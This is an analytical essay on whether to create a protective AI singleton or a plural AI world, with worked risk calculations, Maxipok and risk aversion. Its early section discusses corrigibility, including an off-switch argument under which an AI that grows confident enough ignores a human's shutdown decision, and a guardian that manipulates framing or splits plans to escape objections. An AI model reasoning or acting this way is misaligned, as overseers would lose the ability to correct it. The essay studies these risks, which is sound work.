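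Ministers usually cannot direct a central bank day to day, but a legislature can change its powers. Congress gave each of the first two American central banks a twenty-year charter. It let the first lapse in 1811 and then had trouble paying for the War of 1812. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the second, which ended in 1836. The country had no central bank until 1913 and suffered several banking panics in the meantime. The Federal Reserve also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927. The expiry clauses ended the first two banks' authority as intended, but they also removed protection that people later missed. If a guardian's authority lapsed, even a short gap might allow an extinction that nobody could undo.

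Courts and central banks accept correction partly because they have no armies. An AI guardian would have overwhelming force, so its designers would have to make it willing to accept shutdown. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to defeat challenges but need not use that ability. A guardian that always obeyed shutdown orders could therefore be a singleton and still be open to correction, for as long as it remained willing to obey.

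One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to them. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is +1. If it lets a person who knows the true value decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is +5. The AI therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. But if the AI becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, acting alone is worth 9.82 and deferring about 9.40, so the AI has a reason to ignore the person.

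The second case resembles an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, raised against the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color but not about the paperclips, so its uncertainty doesn't protect people from its main mistake. A guardian would have to remain willing to accept shutdown even after it became better informed than the people who could shut it down.

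Those people also need to understand what the guardian is doing. Goertzel (2011) suggests in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that a guardian might be the best way for people to reach a later technological transformation guided by their own values. One safeguard he proposes is a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny* replied that people's objections depend on how an action is presented, which the guardian could manipulate. The guardian could also divide an objectionable plan into parts that look harmless, or people might come to trust it so much that they never objected.

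Another idea is a "last judge", a final check on an AI's plans by a wiser, better-informed version of a person, as modeled by the AI. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* points out that whatever mind this process produced would control the off switch. A mistake in the process could therefore put the wrong mind in charge of correcting the AI, so this safeguard, too, depends on the system it is meant to check.

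### Armstrong's warning about improvements

Better designs might make a singleton less dangerous without making it worth creating. In *Singleton*, Armstrong considers complete transparency, American-style freedom of speech, federalism and private gun ownership as possible protections against tyranny. He warns that even if one of these features would improve a singleton, it doesn't follow that having a singleton is better than having none.

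Suppose a world government would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that tyranny would be as bad as extinction. If the risk of tyranny is 4 per cent with transparency and 7 per cent without it, the government is worth creating either way. If the risks are 12 and 20 per cent, it is not worth creating even with transparency. Transparency changes the decision only if the two risks fall on either side of 10 per cent, such as 8 and 12 per cent.

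One reader rightly objected that transparency still matters to anyone who already intends to create a singleton. Armstrong's warning concerns the earlier decision of whether to create one. It applies especially to designs that limit the severity of failure, because they often reduce protection too. A switch that prevents half of all tyrannies may not be an improvement if it also lets enemies disable the singleton during a war.

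### The case for many AIs

Plural AI is the main alternative to a singleton with safeguards. Naam argues that if billions of people had access to powerful AI, they could check one another and no group could dominate the rest. He expects accidents and misuse, but points out that technologies from the printing press to cell phones also caused harm and still improved people's lives overall.

Having many AIs could also help people who were too weak to control any one of them. If two superintelligences of similar strength came into conflict, human support might decide which one won. People could ask AIs of unrelated design, which would be less likely to collude than copies of one system, to criticize each other's advice. Personal AI agents could find partners and negotiate agreements with little effort, which might solve some coordination problems without a central authority.

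seL4, the core of an operating system, is a small software example of this approach. It gives each part of a computer only the access it needs. In a test for DARPA, the American military's research agency, hackers who controlled one part of a drone helicopter's computer could not reach the parts that flew it. A world of separate AIs might contain failures in a similar way, but a singleton's designers could also divide its systems like this.

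The strongest reply holds even if no AI escapes control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power artificial superintelligence (ASI) will give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Naam's objection that fears of runaway AI are hypothetical does not answer this, because an AI that obeyed everyone perfectly would also obey someone who wanted to kill millions, giving one person an ability that the printing press never did.

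A world in which many people have powerful AI is safe only if defense keeps pace with attack. Suppose a billion people have powerful AI, one in a million of them tries to cause a global catastrophe, and defenses stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. That makes 1,000 attempts, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require defenses that stop 99.999 per cent of attempts.

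AI would also strengthen defense, and defenders could learn from failed attacks. The balance between attack and defense may differ between fields. A company can repair a software flaw within hours, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public, and the virus had spread around the world by then. Where defense lags, a plural world could close some of the gap with limited central controls, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and remain decentralized. If defense fell further behind, those controls would have to cover more, and the body enforcing them would eventually need the same powers that make a singleton's failure so severe.

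## How severity changes the comparison of risks

A safeguard that makes a guardian's failure milder often makes the guardian weaker too. Whether to accept a weaker guardian, or to have one at all, depends on how likely each kind of failure is and how severe it would be. The comparison below combines likelihood and severity, using illustrative numbers to show how they interact. These numbers are not estimates of the real risks.

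### One calculation for both worlds

Let a good long-term future be worth 100 and extinction 0. Suppose that a protective singleton fails at most once, with probability p = 10 per cent. A fraction f = 60 per cent of such failures are permanent, and a permanent failure leaves a future worth D. The singleton's expected loss, measured from a good future, is

L_S = p × f × (100 − D).

In the decentralized world, a catastrophe strikes with probability c = 10 per cent in each century. A fraction r = 2 per cent of catastrophes are permanent, which here means extinction. The hazard rate of permanent loss is h = c × r, or 0.2 per cent per century. If the danger lasts for T centuries, the expected loss is

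L_M = 100 × [1 − (1 − h)^T].

The term (1 − h)^T is the chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe for T centuries. When T is 50, this chance is 90.5 per cent, so the decentralized world has a 9.5 per cent chance of permanent loss and an expected loss of 9.5. The singleton has only a 6 per cent chance of permanent loss, but its expected loss depends on D, which may be above or far below zero according to how one ranks tyranny against extinction.

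| Value of a permanently failed singleton (D) | Singleton's expected loss | Decentralized world's expected loss over 50 centuries | Centuries of danger that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 6 | 9.5 | 31 |
| −59 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| −100 | 12 | 9.5 | 64 |

If a permanent failure is as bad as extinction, the singleton is better than the decentralized world. If it is as far below extinction as a good future is above it, the singleton is worse, even though permanent failure is less likely under a singleton. The two are equally good when D is about −59. So in this example, the singleton is worse only if its failure is considerably worse than extinction. A total and permanent failure is not enough, because extinction is also total and permanent.

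Conditional severity, the expected loss given a failure, is misleading when used alone. With D at 0, a singleton's failure causes a loss of 60 points on average, thirty times the 2 points lost in a catastrophe in the decentralized world. The singleton is still the better choice, because about five catastrophes are expected in the decentralized world over 50 centuries.

Both formulas assign no loss to a recoverable disaster, which makes sense only if the future after recovery is vastly longer than the disaster. If each recoverable catastrophe cost 0.1 points, the decentralized world would lose about half a point more, and the break-even value of D would fall to about −67. Someone who cared mainly about people living in the next few centuries would give these disasters much more weight.

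### Which inputs matter most

The break-even value of D is 100 − L_M/(p × f), and the singleton is the better choice if D is above it. The table shows how the break-even value changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Original value | Break-even D if the input halves | Break-even D if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the singleton fails (p) | 10% | −218 | 21 |
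| Share of its failures that are permanent (f) | 60% | −218 | 5 (at 100%, the maximum) |
| Hazard rate in the decentralized world (h) | 0.2% | 19 | −203 |
| Centuries of danger (T) | 50 | 19 | −202 |

The inputs roughly multiply one another, so halving or doubling any of them has a similar effect, and the ones people know least about matter most. Nobody has run a singleton, so there is no track record for estimating p, and published estimates of permanent tyranny are for other events. The share of catastrophes that are permanent, r, is hardly better known. Even if r were 5 per cent, there would be a 36 per cent chance that twenty catastrophes in a row were all recoverable, so a record with no permanent catastrophes is weak evidence that r is tiny. D differs from the other inputs because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

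The result also depends on the assumption that a singleton prevents every permanent catastrophe unless it fails. If a quarter of the hazard remained, the singleton's expected loss would rise by about 2.3 points, and the break-even D would move from −59 to −20.

The calculation also assumes that every permanent loss in the decentralized world is an extinction, but some might be tyrannies as bad as the singleton's. If 10 per cent of them were, the break-even D would fall to −70, and if 30 per cent were, it would fall to −112. If more than about 63 per cent were, no value of D would make the singleton worse, because a tyranny that bad would be more likely in the decentralized world than under the singleton.

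Finally, the comparison assumes that the singleton has only one chance to fail. Hanson's argument about collective suicide is a reason to spread the risk over time instead. If the singleton's 10 per cent chance of failure is spread evenly over the 50 centuries, and both worlds then continue at the same rates, the break-even D over 1,000 centuries is about −21. It gets closer to zero as the period grows. Given enough time, both worlds are almost certain to suffer a permanent loss, so the comparison depends almost entirely on which loss is worse.

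### How long the danger lasts

The case for a singleton is much stronger if the decentralized world will stay dangerous for a long time. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is now much higher than it used to be, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. They cite Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk never fell, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

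At that rate, the singleton in the example would be better unless D were below about −1,300. But Ord attributes most of the risk to misaligned AI, which could also destroy a world trying to build an AI guardian. A singleton might therefore remove much less of the risk than the calculation assumes.

Jebari and Adler expect the danger to end when a "world system of governance" emerges. This could range from a close union of sovereign states to a central world state. It would make war between great powers less likely and reduce the rivalry that leads them to develop dangerous weapons carelessly. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. A world system would also make cooperation safer. Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk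 of extinction.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help enough. A world state would care about all of humanity, but the United States already has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world state's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about twenty times as strong as the United States'. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would work by changing how states treat one another, not by making governments care more. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races, but a weaker one for a small group that makes a virus, since such a group could act without any rivalry between states.

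Thorstad argues more generally that protecting one century gains surprisingly little if the danger never ends. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, this is because a high risk leaves only a short future to save, while a low risk leaves little to reduce. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is h in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − h)/h, and halving the risk in this century alone adds v/2, whatever h is. A singleton could add far more, because it might also reduce the risk in every later century. If the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive for about 500 more centuries. Permanently cutting the risk to 0.05 per cent would raise that to about 2,000.

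The political scientist Alexander Wendt, on whom Jebari and Adler partly rely, guesses that a world state will arise within about 200 years. If it arose peacefully and ended the danger, T would be 2 instead of 50, and the decentralized world's expected loss would be only 0.4. Rushing to create a riskier singleton now would then be a mistake unless D were above 93. The realist John Mearsheimer thinks that states will never give up power voluntarily and that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler answer that modern weapons have made oceans less of a barrier. They also count the stability of a world system in its favor, but it would also prolong a bad one.

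### A safer world that is worth less

The comparison so far gives a successful singleton the full value of 100. *Beyond Existential Risk* drops that assumption in its bioweapons example, "Strong World Government", where removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x stands for an action and b for the baseline of doing nothing special. The action's overall impact is

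(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the term after it is its trajectory impact. The world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 100 to 95. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4. In cases like this, the government is worthwhile only if the percentage points of risk it removes exceed the percentage of value it loses.

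The same small loss in the value of success reverses the earlier comparison. If a successful singleton is worth 95 instead of 100, its expected value with D at 0 is 0.94 × 95 = 89.3, against 90.5 for the decentralized world. The singleton is then worse even if its failure is no worse than extinction. This 5 per cent loss lowers the singleton's expected value as much as lowering D by 78 points would, because the singleton succeeds much more often than it fails. People who compare world orders by their worst failures can easily overlook this loss.

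A singleton might also raise the value of the future. The world spent $2.4 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, and Jebari and Adler point out that a world system would free some of that money, though it might not go to better uses. A singleton could also stop competition from eroding people's values. If competition would reduce the value of the decentralized world's future by 5 per cent, the two losses would cancel out, and the original comparison would stand.

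### Maxipok and the dichotomy behind it

Bostrom's Maxipok rule would still choose the world government. It says that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The world government raises that probability from 99 to 100 per cent, because the 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

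Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes alike. In the worked comparison it favors the singleton, which has a 6 per cent chance of permanent loss against 9.5 per cent for the decentralized world, even if D is −100 and the singleton's expected loss is greater. Someone who accepts the severity argument therefore has a reason to reject Maxipok as a complete guide, or to add a separate rule about outcomes worse than extinction. Bostrom agrees that reducing the probability of such outcomes is important.

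MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok depends on Dichotomy, the assumption that possible futures fall into two clusters, one close to worthless and one extremely valuable, and that nothing people do can produce a future in between. If Dichotomy is true, trajectory impacts are negligible, and only the chance of landing in the good cluster matters. They consider three defenses of Dichotomy.

According to one defense, any civilization that is good enough will gradually reach a near-best state, so the world government's 5 per cent damage would eventually be repaired. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator or a misguided majority might never learn what is good, or might not care. Another defense holds that value has an upper limit, so most futures in which civilization survives would be nearly as good as the best. But there is probably no similar limit on how bad a future could be.

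The last defense is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. There is some evidence that experiences differ this much. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, so large increases in the stimulus feel small, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They add that if different groups controlled different parts of space, some might find the best use and others not, so the total value would fall somewhere in between.

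Uncertainty about Dichotomy weakens Maxipok further. Suppose someone assigns probability q to Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, the world government gains 1 point, and if it isn't, the government loses 4. The government is then worthwhile on average only if q exceeds 80 per cent. This threshold falls if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, to about 29 per cent if good futures would be ten times as valuable. MacAskill and Assadi distrust lowering the threshold this way, because the same reasoning would let ever more extreme and less likely theories dominate every decision.

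The best defense of Bostrom's rule is a more modest one that Owen Cotton-Barratt makes in a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay. He argues that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. Bostrom also called it at best a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt thinks Maxipok needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could become locked in and move humanity away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. Those things would then be existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already counts.

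This is a good reply to Strong World Government. A government that locked in authoritarian control forever might well destroy far more than 5 per cent of the future's value. If there were a 6 per cent chance that it destroyed most of that value, Maxipok would also rule it out as a way to remove a 1 per cent risk. The example counts against Maxipok only if moderate permanent losses are fairly likely. Cotton-Barratt concedes that some are possible, for instance if a good civilization and a bad one split the universe equally.

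Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues for keeping the rule because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

The case for improving the future, beyond ensuring survival, is strongest if survival is already likely and the future is likely to be mediocre. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how well a surviving civilization does. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value, the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Certain survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the value achieved after survival would raise it to 16 per cent. *Beyond Maxipok* accordingly stresses raising the chance of great futures and lowering the chance of hellish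 ones. That goal gives little practical direction, so the paper proposes a nearer target of good reflective governance, meaning institutions that can decide well about the future.

### Risk aversion

Expected value gives a small chance of a terrible outcome no more weight than its probability. Many people would give it more, especially when choosing for others. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for doing so in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

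One way to be risk-averse is to square the probability of the better outcome, multiply the result by the gain over the worse outcome, and add the value of the worse outcome. With D at −100, the singleton is worth −100 + 200 × 0.94², or about 77, and the decentralized world is worth 100 × 0.905², or about 82. The decentralized world is better by about 5 points, compared with 2.5 when the probabilities are not squared.

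The risk-averse rule barely changes the break-even value of D, which moves from −59 to −56, because it penalizes the decentralized world's risk of extinction almost as heavily as the singleton's risk of tyranny. When D is 0, the rule increases the singleton's lead from 3.5 points to 6.5. Risk aversion of this kind mostly strengthens a preference that people already have. Other kinds give terrible outcomes more weight regardless of their probability, which has the same effect as lowering D. Comparing only the worst possible outcomes gives no guidance, because a decentralized world could end in the same tyranny.

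Pettigrew reaches a more disturbing conclusion. Preventing extinction may make a long miserable future more likely as well as a long happy one. Under the rule of squared probabilities, extinction would be better than a future with more than a 29 per cent chance of being worth −100 and otherwise worth 100. Under ordinary expected value, that chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. A singleton that protected humanity perfectly would still face this problem, because it would ensure survival.

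### When nobody knows the inputs

Using a middle value for an unknown input can give the wrong answer. Suppose the decentralized world's hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2 per cent per century. The loss over 50 centuries would be about 1 or 64 per cent, so the average would be about 32 per cent, more than three times the loss at the middle value of 0.2 per cent. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore strengthens the case for a singleton.

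Uncertainty about D has the opposite effect. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that a failed singleton would be no worse than extinction, but give a 1 per cent chance to a hell worth −10,000. The average D is then −100, which makes the singleton worse than the decentralized world in the original example. The next table shows how many points better or worse the singleton is for different combinations, with its chance of permanent failure still at 6 per cent.

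| Hazard rate per century | D = 20 | D = 0 | D = −100 | D = −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | −4 | −5 | −11 | −65 |
| 0.2% | +5 | +4 | −2 | −56 |
| 2% | +59 | +58 | +52 | −2 |

Unless D is extremely low, the comparison depends mostly on the hazard rate. Two people who both think a tyranny would be as bad as extinction could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the risk of pandemics and war.

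The average may keep growing as worse outcomes are included. Suppose each hell ten times as bad as the last is only five times less likely. Each step to a worse hell then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, limited only by the resources within humanity's reach. The least likely and least understood outcomes would determine the comparison, which is the same difficulty that MacAskill and Assadi find with extreme theories of value. One response is to prefer choices that do reasonably well across the whole table, even if they are not the best in any cell. Another is to find out more before choosing.

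### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable if people will learn something they can still act on. Suppose that D is −100 and that the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.02 per cent or 2 per cent. Founding a singleton now is worth 88, and never founding one is worth about 68 on average. If people could learn the true rate within a century, they would stay decentralized in the safer case and found a singleton in the dangerous one. This plan is worth about 93 after allowing for the chance of extinction during that century.

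People might also learn to build a better singleton. If a century of research halved its chance of failure, founding it then would be worth 94, against 88 now. Waiting would be better if the chance of a permanent catastrophe in that century was below about 6 per cent. The example's rate of 0.2 per cent is far below that, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is well above it. Whether to wait therefore depends much more on the risk over the next century than on the risk over thousands of years.

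The argument assumes that a decentralized world can become a singleton later, while a singleton can't easily become decentralized again. This is a reasonable assumption because a singleton has the power to stop rivals from forming and would have to use it to protect anyone. Members can sometimes leave a union of states, as Britain left the European Union in 2020 under a clause that allows it, but a world authority that exists to control weapons that could kill everyone can hardly let a member leave and build them. Even a successful singleton would therefore be hard to undo, so people who founded one by mistake would lose the chance to correct it.

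Waiting also risks irreversible harm, since a rival could seize power or competing groups could divide up space. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and it could happen without a singleton. They suggest postponing particular irreversible decisions, for instance with international limits on the computing power developers use for AI. This would delay some lock-ins without creating a supreme authority, though someone would still have to enforce the limits.

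A delay can also last until the opportunity is gone. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Bertrand Russell argued in the following years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept such control. In 1949 the Soviets tested their own bomb, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. The world has nevertheless avoided nuclear war since then.
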